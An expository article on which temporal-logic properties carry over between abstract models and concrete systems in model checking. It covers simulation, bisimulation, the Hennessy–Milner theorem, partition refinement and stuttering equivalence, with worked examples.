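# Which temporal properties carry over from an abstract model to the real system: simulation, bisimulation and over-approximation

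## Transition systems, temporal logic and what it means to preserve a property

Model checking automatically checks whether a system, such as a program, a circuit or a communication protocol, has a desired property. A model checker takes a mathematical model of the system and a formula for the property, searches the states that the model can reach, and reports whether the formula holds, usually with a counterexample if it doesn't. The full system often has too many states to search, or infinitely many. Engineers then build a smaller abstract model, check that instead, and infer that the concrete system (the one they want to know about) has the same property.

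Whether a property of the abstract model also holds in the concrete system depends on how the two are related and on the property's logical form. Since 1971, computer scientists have proved theorems about which combinations of relation and logical form allow this inference.

### Why check a small model

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables and components, a problem known as state explosion. *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems*, by Dams, Gerth and Grumberg, states that in the worst case the number of states doubles with every extra bit of memory the program may access. A program with 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, can therefore have about 10⁹⁰ states.

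Better search techniques have greatly increased the number of states a model checker can handle. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) recounts that an early checker of the 1980s handled a protocol with 20 states. Special languages for describing transition systems raised the limit to several thousand states. Binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing boolean formulas, raised it to 10²⁰ and later to more than 10¹⁰⁰. Clarke, Grumberg and Long added abstraction to these techniques and verified a pipelined arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

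A program with a single unbounded integer variable has infinitely many states, so listing them faster doesn't help, but abstraction can. If the property depends only on the integer's parity, two abstract values, even and odd, can replace the integer, and each abstract state then represents infinitely many concrete states. Grumberg points out in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* that engineers have to derive such a model directly from the program text, because the purpose of abstraction is to avoid building the full model.

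### Transition systems

The abstract model and the concrete system are both transition systems. A transition system, which Grumberg calls a Kripke model, consists of a set of states, a set of initial states among them, a relation that contains the pair (s, t) whenever the system can step from s to t, and a labelling that gives the basic facts true in each state. A run is an infinite sequence of states in which the system can step from each state to the next.

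Take a machine with four states: idle, busy-a, busy-b and off. It starts in idle, and it has these steps:

- from idle to busy-a or to busy-b;
- from busy-a back to idle, or to off;
- from busy-b only to busy-b itself;
- from off only to off itself.

An observer cannot tell the two busy states apart, so both have the label "busy", while idle and off have their own names as labels. One of the machine's runs is idle, busy-a, idle, busy-a, then off forever. The observer sees idle, busy, idle, busy, then off forever.

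The step from off to itself changes nothing, but it keeps the run infinite. Grumberg requires every state to have at least one successor. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, get the same effect by forever repeating the final state of a terminating execution.

### Temporal logic

Temporal logic adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. Over a single run, with p and q standing for facts about states, they are:

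- X p: p holds in the next state;
- F p: p holds now or in some later state;
- G p: p holds now and in every later state;
- p U q: q holds in some state, and p holds in every state before it.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has only these operators and "and", "or" and "not". For example, the LTL formula GF p means that p holds infinitely often. An LTL formula is true of a system when it is true of every run from an initial state.

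Branching-time logics also have two path quantifiers, A ("on all runs from here") and E ("on some run from here"). Leslie Lamport compared a linear-time logic with a branching-time logic in one shared notation and concluded that linear time was better for concurrent programs. The shared notation obscured the fact that "sometimes p" and "not never p" mean the same in linear time but differ in his branching-time reading. There, "sometimes p" means AF p (on all runs p eventually holds), while "not never p" means EF p (on some run p eventually holds). Emerson and Halpern's *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (1986) responded by making this difference explicit in CTL*, a logic in which either quantifier can stand before any linear-time formula.

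CTL is the part of CTL* in which every temporal operator directly follows a quantifier. Examples from Grumberg show where CTL and LTL differ. In the first row, cs₁ means that process 1 is in its critical section, the code that only one process may execute at a time, and cs₂ means the same for process 2.

| Formula | Meaning | In CTL? | In LTL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG ¬(cs₁ ∧ cs₂) | the two processes are never in their critical sections together | yes | yes |
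| AG(request → AF grant) | a grant eventually follows every request | yes | yes, as G(request → F grant) |
| A(GF enabled → GF executed) | a step that is possible infinitely often also happens infinitely often | no | yes |
| AG EF reset | from every reachable state, some run leads to a reset | yes | no |

So neither logic contains the other, and CTL* contains both.

A system with two states, work and reset, shows why no LTL formula can express AG EF reset. The system starts in work and can step from work to work, from work to reset, and from reset back to work. AG EF reset holds because a reset always remains possible. Deleting the step from work to reset makes AG EF reset false, but every LTL formula that was true of the system is still true, because every remaining run was a run before.

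### All runs or some run

Removing runs cannot make a true LTL formula false, because LTL formulas are universal, meaning that they hold when every run satisfies them. An existential property holds when some run of a certain kind exists, so removing runs can make it false but adding runs cannot. The universal fragment of CTL* is called ACTL*, and the existential fragment is called ECTL*.

The formula ¬AG p contains the quantifier A, but it is equivalent to EF ¬p, so it is existential. For this reason, Grumberg defines the universal and existential fragments on formulas in which "not" appears only before basic facts. AG EF reset contains both quantifiers, so it belongs to neither fragment.

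Researchers disagree about how much existential properties are needed. Emerson and Halpern thought linear time generally adequate for verifying a finished program, where one usually cares about all runs, but wanted branching time for specifying programs that must keep several choices open. Lamport, in a note on his paper *Proving Possibility Properties*, holds that nobody should want a possibility as a correctness property. He argues that knowing a cash machine might pay out is useless, since a meteorite strike might make it pay someone without an account. The customer wants it to pay out after the right sequence of buttons is pressed. Lamport does use possibility to check the specification. If the model contains no run on which the customer presses a button, the model is wrong. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) likewise treats "P is always possible" as a check that an abstract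 program means what its author intended.

The point about the cash machine seems right, but it depends on the requirement including the customer's actions. If a specification leaves open whether anyone will ever press the button, "it can still happen" may be the strongest true statement.

### Safety and liveness

Another distinction is between safety and liveness properties, which concern what happens along a run. Informally, a safety property holds when nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property holds when something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider gave the now standard definition of liveness, alongside a definition of safety, treating a property P as a set of infinite sequences of states.

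- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has an infinite continuation β such that αβ is in P. No finite run can refute P, because the good thing could still come.

These definitions cover all sequences of states, including ones that a given program cannot produce. A particular program may make the good thing impossible, and an engineer who knows the program can see this without observing an infinite execution.

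Mutual exclusion and first-come, first-served ordering are safety properties. Termination and freedom from starvation are liveness properties. Freedom from starvation means that a process makes progress infinitely often, so the good thing that must happen is an infinite collection of events rather than a single event.

Many properties combine safety and liveness. The formula p U q combines a safety requirement, that p does not fail before q holds, with a liveness requirement, that q eventually holds. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let C be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every sequence except those in C but not in P. P is then the intersection of C and L. If L were not a liveness property, some finite sequence α would have all its continuations in C but outside P. Removing those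 continuations from C would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of C.

The split between safety and liveness matters in practice because the two are proved differently. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) uses automata to work out this connection between properties and proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that every step keeps true. Proving liveness requires a measure that keeps decreasing until the good thing happens and that cannot decrease forever.

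The liveness property "the program eventually halts" sets no time limit, so a program that halts after a billion years satisfies it. Lamport concedes that liveness is useless in theory, but argues that it helps in practice because eventual termination is easier to prove than termination within a time limit, and a program that never halts cannot meet any time limit.

Dams and colleagues classify properties as universal or existential and as safety or liveness, which gives four combinations. For existential properties, "safety" and "liveness" describe the condition on the run that E requires to exist.

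| | Safety | Liveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Universal** | AG p: p holds in every reachable state. *Two processes never print at the same time.* | AF p: on every run, p eventually holds. *The program halts, whatever its input.* |
| **Existential** | EG p: on some run, p holds for ever. *Some schedule never uses the backup line.* | EF p: on some run, p eventually holds. *A user can get to the help screen.* |

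Requiring runs to be infinite avoids a problem with universal liveness. Dams and colleagues work in the modal μ-calculus, a logic that builds temporal properties out of "in every next state" and "in some next state". In a state with no successor, "in every next state, p" is true because there is no next state to check. A formula meant to say that every run eventually reaches p could therefore hold in a system that gets stuck before reaching p. They prevent this by adding to the formula for AF p the condition that a next state exists, and they remark that liveness in this sense has an existential character. They also prove that the extra condition makes no difference in a system where every reachable state has a successor.

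### Weak and strong preservation

In Grumberg's terms, an abstraction weakly preserves a property if its truth in the abstract model implies its truth in the concrete system. A property that is false in the model may still be true in the system. Under strong preservation, the property is true in the model if and only if it is true in the system, so falsehood carries over too. Clarke and colleagues call a method "conservative" if it gives weak preservation and "exact" if it gives strong preservation.

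Strong preservation requires the model to agree with the system on every property in question, whether true or false, which limits how much detail the model can leave out. Weak preservation permits much smaller models, but more checks are inconclusive, and the engineer then has to build a finer model. The kind of preservation depends on how the model relates to the system. Simulation, where the model can match every step of the system, gives weak preservation of universal properties, and bisimulation, where the matching works both ways, gives strong preservation of all of CTL*.

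The direction of the implication is easy to get backwards. If engineers know only that every property that holds in the system also holds in the model, they cannot verify a property of the system by checking the model. They can only refute one, because a property that fails in the model must also fail in the system.

One model can also be good for verifying some properties and for refuting others. If the model and the system each have a single initial state, EF crash is false exactly when AG ¬crash is true. So whenever the truth of AG ¬crash carries over from the model to the system, the falsehood of EF crash does too. The truth of EF crash may not carry over, because the model may contain a run that leads to a crash when the real system has none.

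### Three questions about the machine

Merging busy-a and busy-b turns the four-state machine into an abstract model with three states: idle, busy and off. Under existential abstraction, the model has a step from one abstract state to another whenever the machine has a step between some pair of the concrete states they represent. Idle therefore leads to busy; busy leads to idle, to off and to itself; and off leads only to itself. The model keeps the labels that the observer sees, so a formula about idle, busy and off has a meaning in both the model and the machine. A checker can decide each of the following questions for the model, but whether the machine has the same answer is a separate question.

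- Does off stay off? In symbols, AG(off → AG off), a universal safety property.
- Does every run eventually reach off? In symbols, AF off, a universal liveness property.
- Can the machine always still reach off? In symbols, AG EF off, which puts an existential requirement inside a universal one: whatever the machine has done so far, some run from there leads to off.

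## Simulation and bisimulation, and the logics they preserve, 1971 to 1988

The three-state model simulates the four-state machine because it can match every step the machine takes. The two are not bisimilar, because the machine cannot match every step of the model.

### Simulation

Robin Milner introduced simulation as a way to prove programs correct. Programmers often store data in an efficient but unnatural form, such as arrays of characters, while thinking in a natural one, such as strings. In a handwritten memo of 1970, which *where simulation came from* (2025) transcribes in part, Milner proposed relating the states of the real program to those of an "ideal" program that nobody had written. If the ideal program was correct, the real one would be too. Milner published the idea in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971), which treats programs that simulate each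 other as equivalent and the resulting classes of programs as approximations to algorithms.

In the 1970 memo, the real program simulates the ideal one. Model checkers use the word the other way round, so that the abstract model simulates the concrete system. Let C be the concrete system and A the abstract model. In the definition that Katoen (2007) gives in *Simulation Preorder*, a relation R between states of C and states of A is a simulation if it meets three conditions:

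- R relates every initial state of C to some initial state of A.
- Whenever R relates s to t, the two states have the same labels.
- Whenever R relates s to t and C can step from s to s′, A can step from t to some t′ such that R relates s′ to t′.

A simulates C if such a relation exists. For the machine and its model, R relates idle to idle, both busy states to busy, and off to off. To check R, we go through the machine's steps one by one and find a matching step in the model for each. For example, the model's step from busy to off matches the machine's step from busy-a to off. We don't have to look at whole runs. Davide Sangiorgi, a former student of Milner's, considers this local proof method perhaps the most important contribution of the early papers.

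Grumberg, Kupferman and Sheinvald describe an equivalent game between a refuter and a prover in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Simulation of Data-Parameterized Systems*. The refuter moves in C and the prover in A, both starting from the initial states. In each round the refuter takes any step, and the prover must answer with a step to a state that has the same labels. The prover loses if it cannot answer and wins if the game goes on for ever. A simulates C exactly when the prover has a winning strategy.

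The machine does not simulate the model, because the refuter can always win the game. The refuter now moves in the model and first goes from idle to busy. If the prover answers with busy-a, the refuter steps from busy to busy, and the prover cannot match this because busy-a has no step to a busy state. If the prover answers with busy-b, the refuter steps from busy to off, and the prover cannot match this because busy-b has no step to off.

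### Bisimulation

Milner's early papers dealt with sequential programs, which one can often treat as functions from inputs to outputs. Concurrent programs need a finer comparison. Sangiorgi (2012), in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, compares the programs X := 2 and X := 1; X := X + 1. Both leave X equal to 2 when they run alone. If another process executes X := 2 at the same time, the first program still ends with 2, but the second can end with 3, because the other process may act between the second program's two assignments.

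David Park introduced bisimulation in 1981, and Milner built his theory of concurrent processes on it. Logicians and set theorists had arrived at the same notion independently and at roughly the same time, according to Sangiorgi's *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2011). A relation R is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates s to t:

- s and t have the same labels;
- for every step from s to s′ there is a step from t to some t′ such that R relates s′ to t′;
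- for every step from t to t′ there is a step from s to some s′ such that R relates s′ to t′.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. Two systems with one initial state each, as in every example here, are bisimilar if their initial states are. The union of all bisimulations is itself a bisimulation, so it is the largest one, and it relates every pair of bisimilar states.

In the bisimulation game, the refuter chooses in every round which of the two systems to move in, and the prover must answer in the other. This makes bisimulation more demanding than simulation in both directions. Testing whether two systems simulate each other takes two separate games, one for each direction, and the refuter cannot switch systems during either game.

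### Why equal runs and mutual simulation are not enough

Vending machines, an example Sangiorgi also uses, show the difference. Each machine below starts in a state labelled "ready", moves to a state labelled "paid" when it gets a coin, then serves tea or coffee and returns to "ready".

- The open machine has one paid state, which leads to tea and to coffee.
- The split machine has two paid states. One leads only to tea, the other only to coffee.
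- The mixed machine has the open machine's paid state and a second one that leads only to tea.

All three machines produce the same sequences of labels, but the split machine does not simulate the open one. The refuter puts a coin into the open machine, and the prover responds by picking a paid state in the split machine. The refuter then takes the drink that this state cannot serve. Producing the same sequences of labels therefore does not imply simulation or bisimilarity.

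The open and mixed machines simulate each other, because the mixed machine contains the open one and the open machine's single paid state can match both paid states of the mixed one. They are not bisimilar, because the refuter can move the mixed machine into its tea-only state, which the prover has to answer with the open machine's paid state. The refuter then switches to the open machine and takes coffee, which the prover cannot match. The formula AG(paid → EX coffee), which requires that coffee is a possible next step after every payment, is true of the open machine and false of the mixed one. Katoen gives a similar pair.

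The refuter needed to switch sides only once here. Groote and Vaandrager introduced nested simulations, which fill the gap between simulation and bisimulation by limiting the number of switches. In the definition in *The Complexity of Deciding Characteristic Formulae Modulo Nested Simulation* (2025), 1-nested simulation is ordinary simulation, and each further level allows one more switch. If the systems satisfy a mild finiteness condition, states that are equivalent at every level are bisimilar.

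### The Hennessy–Milner theorem

Matthew Hennessy and Milner proved that two states of a system with labels on its steps are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same formulas of their logic. The proof assumes that the system is image-finite, meaning that each state has only finitely many successors for each label. For each label μ, the logic has a formula ⟨μ⟩φ, which is true in a state if some μ-step from it leads to a state where φ holds, and a formula [μ]φ, which is true if every μ-step does. In systems with labels on the states instead, these operators become EX and AX.

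Induction on the length of the formula shows that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. Suppose a bisimulation relates s to t, and EX φ holds at s. Then s has a successor s′ where φ holds, and t has a successor t′ that the bisimulation relates to s′. Since φ is shorter than EX φ, φ holds at t′ by the induction hypothesis, so EX φ holds at t. The cases for "and", "or" and "not" are routine, and this half of the theorem needs no finiteness condition.

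To prove the other half, one shows that the relation "satisfies the same formulas" is itself a bisimulation. Suppose that s and t satisfy the same formulas, that s can step to s′, and that no successor of t satisfies the same formulas as s′. Let t₁, …, tₙ be the successors of t. For each tᵢ there is a formula φᵢ that is true at s′ and false at tᵢ. (If a formula is instead false at s′ and true at tᵢ, its negation serves as φᵢ.) Then EX(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) is true at s and false at t, which contradicts the assumption. The argument needs finite branching because the conjunction would otherwise be infinitely long.

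Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker (2026), in *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library*, checked this proof with the proof assistant Lean. Lean's automation handled the first half almost unaided, but the second half took more work. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (2026) later derived the theorem in a general framework that also allows basic facts about states, provided that bisimilar states agree on them.

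Hennessy and Milner already knew that the second half fails in general. Gazda and Fokkink's *Modal Logic and the Approximation Induction Principle* (2009) describes a counterexample, given here with labels on the states. System P starts in a state labelled "working". For each number n, it can enter a branch on which it stays "working" for n more steps and then stays "done" for ever. System Q has the same branches plus one on which it stays "working" for ever.

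A formula with k nested next-step operators depends only on the first k steps, and in those steps Q's endless branch is the same as a long enough finite branch, so P and Q satisfy the same Hennessy–Milner formulas. They are not bisimilar, because the refuter can enter the endless branch in Q, and every branch the prover can choose in P ends. An infinite conjunction would distinguish the two systems, and so does the short CTL formula AF done, which is true of P and false of Q. Two systems can therefore agree on every finite-depth formula and still differ on a liveness property.

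Gazda and Fokkink mention that the theorem holds for a wider class of systems than the image-finite ones. In these systems, if every finite subset of an infinite set of formulas is true at some successor of a state, then the whole set is true at a single successor of that state. P violates this condition, because for each n it has a successor that can work for at least n steps, but no single successor can do so for every n.

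### Bisimilarity and CTL*

Bisimilar states also agree on formulas about infinite runs. Browne, Clarke and Grumberg (1988) proved that bisimilar states of finite systems in which every state has a successor satisfy the same CTL* formulas. They approximated bisimilarity with a series of relations. E₀ relates states with the same labels. Eₙ₊₁ relates two states if they have the same labels and every step from either state has a matching step from the other, where the two steps lead to Eₙ-related states. Each relation contains the next, so in a finite system the series eventually stops changing, and the final relation is bisimilarity.

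If states s and t are bisimilar, every run from s has a matching run from t, meaning that the two runs' states are bisimilar at each position. The rest is again induction on the formula. If Eψ is true at s, some run from s satisfies ψ, and the matching run from t also satisfies it. The induction works for X and U because the two runs still match from any position onward.

Browne and colleagues also proved that a single CTL formula can describe a finite system completely, up to bisimilarity. Different states can share a label, as busy-a and busy-b do, so listing which labels may follow which is not enough. Browne and colleagues therefore find how many steps ahead one must look to tell apart any two states that are not bisimilar, and write a formula for each state that describes it to that depth. Another formula uses these descriptions to list the permitted steps between states.

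For the four-state machine, one step of lookahead is enough. Assume that every state has exactly one of the labels idle, busy and off, and define

- α = busy ∧ EX idle ∧ EX off ∧ AX(idle ∨ off), which describes busy-a;
- β = busy ∧ AX busy, which describes busy-b.

The following formula then characterises the machine:

idle ∧ AG(idle → EX α ∧ EX β ∧ AX(α ∨ β)) ∧ AG(β → AX β) ∧ AG(off → AX off)

A system without stuck states satisfies this formula exactly when it is bisimilar to the machine. Such a system may have more states than the machine, for instance several copies of idle, but the two satisfy the same CTL* formulas.

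It follows that if any CTL* formula separates two finite systems, some CTL formula does too. Which CTL formula separates them depends on the two systems, and CTL* can still express requirements that CTL cannot. For example, no single CTL formula is equivalent to A(GF enabled → GF executed) in every system. Browne and colleagues proved similar results for formulas without X, using a weaker equivalence that ignores repeated labels.

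### What simulation preserves

Simulation gives one-way versions of these results. Suppose that A simulates C, that each has a single initial state, and that C never gets stuck. Then:

- every ACTL* formula that is true of A is true of C;
- every ECTL* formula that is true of C is true of A.

The first statement holds because any run of C can be matched, one step at a time, with a run of A that has the same labels. So if every run of A satisfies some condition on labels, every run of C does too. If the condition contains further universal path quantifiers, the same reasoning applies from each pair of related states along the two runs. The second statement follows from the first because the negation of an ECTL* formula is equivalent to an ACTL* formula.

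The first statement covers liveness as well as safety. For example, if AF p is true of A, it is true of C. The proof assumes that C never deadlocks, because a run of C that stopped early would match only the beginning of a run of A, and A might reach p later.

These theorems settle only one of the three questions about the machine:

- AG(off → AG off) is true of the model, so it is true of the machine.
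- AF off is false of the model, which can stay in busy for ever. The falsehood of a universal formula does not carry over, so the theorem gives no answer. (AF off is in fact false of the machine too, which can stay in busy-b.)
- AG EF off is true of the model, where busy can always step to off, but false of the machine, which can never leave busy-b. The formula has quantifiers of both kinds, so neither statement covers it.

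The second statement does apply to EF off. The machine can reach off through busy-a, so the model must be able to reach it too. If the engineers had known only that EF off was true of the model, they could not have concluded whether the machine could reach off.

The converse also holds for finite systems without stuck states. Katoen's lectures state that if every ACTL formula true at t is also true at s, then t simulates s. When A does not simulate C, the refuter has a winning strategy, and Grumberg and colleagues note that this strategy corresponds to an ACTL formula that is true of A and false of C. For the vending machines, the formula is AX(AX tea ∨ AX coffee), which says that payment always determines which drink follows. It is true of the split machine and false of the open one. Its two disjuncts correspond to the refuter's replies to the prover's two possible choices.

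No LTL formula can separate those two machines, because whether a run satisfies an LTL formula depends only on the run's sequence of labels. For the same reason, if A can produce every label sequence that C can produce (inclusion of runs), then every LTL formula true of A is true of C. The converse also holds on finite systems, because if C has a run whose labels A cannot produce, then there is some finite beginning of that run whose labels A cannot produce either. A formula built from X operators can forbid this beginning, and that formula is true of A and false of C.

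Simulation implies inclusion of runs as long as C never gets stuck. Inclusion does not imply simulation in general, as the vending machines show. It does if A is deterministic, meaning that each state has at most one successor for each combination of labels, because the prover then never has to choose between moves.

### Partition refinement

To find the smallest system that is bisimilar to a given finite one, an algorithm has to work out which states are bisimilar and merge them. Partition refinement does this by starting with groups that are too large and splitting them:

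1. Put states with the same labels in the same group.
2. Pick a group G. In every group, separate the states that have a step into G from those that have none.
3. Repeat step 2 until no choice of G splits any group.

The algorithm first puts the machine's states into the groups {idle}, {busy-a, busy-b} and {off}. Now let G be {idle}. Busy-a has a step into G and busy-b has none, so the group of busy states splits. Every group now has a single state, so the algorithm stops.

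The smallest system bisimilar to the machine therefore has four states, as many as the machine itself, so no three-state model strongly preserves CTL*. Merging states that simulate each other would not reduce the machine either. Busy-b cannot match busy-a's step to idle, and busy-a cannot match busy-b's step to itself because busy-a has no step to a busy state. If busy-b had the same steps as busy-a, both methods would merge them, and the resulting three-state model would agree with the machine on every CTL* formula.

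An algorithm for simulation works with pairs of states instead of groups, because s may simulate t without t simulating s. The algorithm in Katoen's *Simulation Quotienting* (2006) starts with all pairs of states that have the same labels. It deletes a pair (s, t) if s has a step that t cannot match using the pairs that remain. Each deletion can make further pairs fail, and the pairs left at the end make up the simulation relation. With n states and m steps, a direct implementation takes O(m·n³) time. Recording which pairs each deletion affects reduces this to about O(m·n).

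The table compares the costs, taking m to be at least n.

| Relation between A and C | What carries over on finite systems without stuck states | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|
| A has every run of C | LTL truths, from A to C | PSPACE-complete |
| A simulates C | ACTL* truths from A to C; ECTL* truths from C to A | O(m·n) |
| A and C are bisimilar | All CTL* truths and falsehoods, both ways | O(m log n) |

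PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest solvable with polynomial memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them. Grumberg and colleagues point out that this is why even researchers who specify systems by their runs often check simulation instead of inclusion of runs. If the check succeeds, the runs are included, but they may also be included when it fails.

Bisimilarity takes less time to compute than simulation, although it is the stricter relation. It can be stored as a partition, which assigns each of the n states to one group, whereas a simulation relation can contain up to n² pairs, so writing it out can take n² steps. The best partition-refinement algorithms also choose their splits so that they process each state only about log n times. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) proves that algorithms of this kind cannot do better than order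 (m + n) log n in the worst case, where m is the number of transitions. This bound does not depend on any unproved hypothesis, but it does not rule out a faster algorithm of a different kind.

The evidence that simulation is inherently harder to decide than bisimilarity has weakened. In *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Simulation*, Groote and Martens (2024) showed that an algorithm that decides whether one state simulates another in substantially less than n² time would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no algorithm for logical satisfiability does much better than trying every assignment. They concluded that simulation is fundamentally harder. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The reduction by Groote and Martens is still correct, but it no longer gives a lower bound.

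Cairo and Rizzi (2016), in *The Complexity of Simulation and Matrix Multiplication*, had already proved, without relying on the hypothesis, that any algorithm that computes the simulation relation in O(n^α) time can also multiply two n × n Boolean matrices in O(n^α) time. In a system with close to n² steps, computing bisimilarity takes about n² log n time, so simulation is harder to compute on such systems if Boolean matrix multiplication needs substantially more than n² time. The result does not rule out simulation algorithms faster than the usual n³ one, because matrices can be multiplied in less than n³ time. Cairo and Rizzi used fast matrix multiplication to compute simulation in about n^2.38 time on systems without cycles.

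## Logics without "next" and steps that change nothing visible, 1983 to 1997

Simulation and bisimulation match each step of one system with a single step of the other, which is too strict when one step of a specification takes several steps in the implementation. A specification may increase x from 0 to 1 in a single step, while the machine code loads x into a register, adds one, and stores the result. The load and the addition leave x at 0. The specification has no step that leaves x at 0, so it doesn't simulate the machine code, even though an observer who watches only x sees it go from 0 to 1 in both. According to *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 1993), proving such implementations correct was a major puzzle in the late 1970s.

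### Lamport's argument against "next"

Lamport introduced the idea that specifications should allow stuttering steps, which change nothing visible, in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983), and has explained it with clocks ever since. In *The Specification Language TLA+* (Lamport, 2008), the specification of a clock that shows only the hour requires each step to increase the hour. A clock that also shows minutes ought to satisfy it, because the specification doesn't forbid other displays, but that clock changes the hour only on every 60th step. The specification must therefore allow any finite number of stuttering steps between one change of the hour and the next.

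A formula is invariant under stuttering if adding or removing finite repetitions of a state never changes its truth. Formulas with the "next" operator X can lack this property. "Whenever the display reads 11:23, it reads 11:24 in the next state" is true of a clock that shows hours and minutes. It becomes false if the clock also shows seconds, because many successive states then read 11:23. The original temporal logic for programs, due to Amir Pnueli, had "always" and "eventually" but no "next", and Lamport notes that all its formulas are invariant under stuttering. Most of the richer logics that followed also contain formulas that are not.

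*Stuttering Steps* (Lamport, 2018) compares a run to the frames of a video. A faster camera records the same state on more frames, but the video still shows the same system, so it should satisfy the same specification. Because no single clock drives all systems, a step count has no fixed meaning from one system to another. Browne and colleagues call the "next" operator, X, dangerous for a similar reason. It refers to the next state of the whole system, but an engineer may mean the next state of one process, and another process may move first.

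The argument is weaker for a circuit whose parts share one clock, because "in the next cycle" means the same in the model and the circuit if both advance once per clock cycle. The argument seems right for programs and protocols, although few designers of specification languages have followed it. In 2019 Lamport wrote in *Advanced Topics* that he knew of no state-based formalism except his own, TLA, that requires every specification to allow stuttering.

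### Stuttering equivalence and stuttering bisimulation

Two runs are stuttering equivalent if one can cut both into finite, nonempty blocks so that the states in the two first blocks all have the same labels, as do the states in the two second blocks, and so on. Merz's *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance* (2026) gives examples with letters as labels. Repeating abbccca for ever is equivalent to repeating aaaabc for ever, because both reduce to abcabc… when one removes consecutive repeats. Repeating abac is not equivalent to repeating aaaabcc, because only the first returns to a between b and c.

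If every run of the concrete system is stuttering equivalent to some run of the abstract model, every LTL formula without X that is true of the model is true of the system. Formulas with path quantifiers need a relation between states, as they did in the step-for-step case. A stuttering bisimulation is a relation R with these properties whenever it relates s to t:

- s and t have the same labels.
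- For every step from s to s′, there is a finite path t₀, …, tₙ that starts at t, such that R relates s to every state before tₙ, and relates s′ to tₙ. The path may have no steps at all, in which case R relates s′ to t itself.
- The same holds with the roles of s and t exchanged.

Suppose that in both versions of the increment, the labels record only the value of x and the system stays in its final state forever.

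- The one-step system goes from x = 0 to x = 1.
- The three-step system passes through three states with x = 0 (before the load, after the load and after the addition) and then reaches x = 1.

R relates each of the three-step system's three x = 0 states to the one-step system's x = 0 state, and the two final states to each other. When the three-step system loads x, the one-step system stays in the same state. When the one-step system increases x, the three-step system matches it with up to three steps. The two systems agree on every CTL* formula without X, including AF(x = 1), but AX(x = 1) is true only of the one-step system. The comparison assumes that no other process writes to x. If another process can, both models must include it, because the store would overwrite anything that process wrote after the load.

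### Endless invisible steps

The definition so far does not account for systems that can take invisible steps forever. For example, a third system has to wait for a lock before it increases x. It has one state with x = 0, from which it can either step to x = 1 or retry the lock and stay in the same state. Relating states with equal labels meets all the conditions above, because the one-step system can match every retry by staying in its current state. But AF(x = 1) is true of the one-step system and false of the third, which can retry forever. An endless run of invisible steps is called a divergence.

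A relation that ignores divergence still preserves safety properties without X, since a violation shows up after finitely many steps and the relation matches every finite part of a run. It also preserves AG EF(x = 1), because a finite path is enough to show that x = 1 is reachable. It does not preserve AF(x = 1), which depends on infinite runs. In *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection*, van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka show that ignoring divergence gives the same result as first adding a step from every state to itself and then comparing with divergence taken into account. Ignoring divergence in effect allows every system to pause for ever in any state, so "eventually p" is guaranteed only where p already holds.

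To preserve "eventually" properties again, one adds the condition that if an execution can stay in a group of equivalent states for ever from one state, an execution can do so from every state in the group. This condition separates the two x = 0 states, because the waiting system can stay at x = 0 for ever and the one-step system can't.

In *Three Logics for Branching Bisimulation*, De Nicola and Vaandrager build the condition into finite systems by adding a state with its own label, and a step to it from every state that is stuck or lies on a cycle of identically labelled states. The blind comparison of the extended systems then detects divergence. The waiting system can step to the added state while x = 0, but the one-step system can reach it only after x has changed.

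Another remedy is to assume that the endless retries don't happen. Weak fairness, in Lamport's definition, means that an operation that stays continuously possible must eventually take place. With weak fairness for the step to x = 1, the waiting system satisfies AF(x = 1) on all its fair runs. The engineer must justify this assumption for the real lock, which may favour another process every time. TLA specifications also need a fairness condition, because a specification that allows stuttering steps otherwise allows the hour clock to stop for ever.

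The extra state makes a deadlock, where no step is possible, look the same as a livelock, where the system takes invisible steps forever. Van Glabbeek and colleagues object that the two have different effects on other components running in parallel. Suppose a second component can take one step, from p to q. It eventually reaches q if the first component is deadlocked, because nothing else can move, but it may never take its step if the first is livelocked. They therefore use a stricter equivalence that separates deadlock from livelock. In systems without deadlocks, the two equivalences are the same.

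### What formulas without "next" can distinguish

Browne and colleagues proved that two finite systems without stuck states satisfy the same CTL* formulas without X if and only if they are stuttering equivalent. Their definition compares whole runs, cut into finite blocks, so it takes divergence into account. As with ordinary bisimulation, if any CTL* formula without X separates two systems, so does some CTL formula without X, and a single such CTL formula describes a finite system up to stuttering equivalence. Van Glabbeek and colleagues later removed the restriction to finite systems by allowing infinite conjunctions.

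To show that equivalent states satisfy the same formulas without X, we match their runs block by block. Suppose a run from s satisfies p U q, and q first holds in the run's k-th block. Every state in a block is equivalent to every state in the corresponding block of the matching run from t. So in the run from t, q holds at the start of the k-th block and p holds throughout the earlier blocks. The argument fails for X because the next state may still be in the current block in one run but in the following block in the other.

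The other half of the theorem is harder to prove than for ordinary bisimulation. In a finite system, two states that are not bisimilar differ at some finite depth. But states that are not stuttering equivalent may have the same finite behaviour apart from repetitions and differ only in their infinite runs, as the one-step and waiting systems do. Browne and colleagues therefore need formulas with EG, which can express that a run stays in one group for ever.

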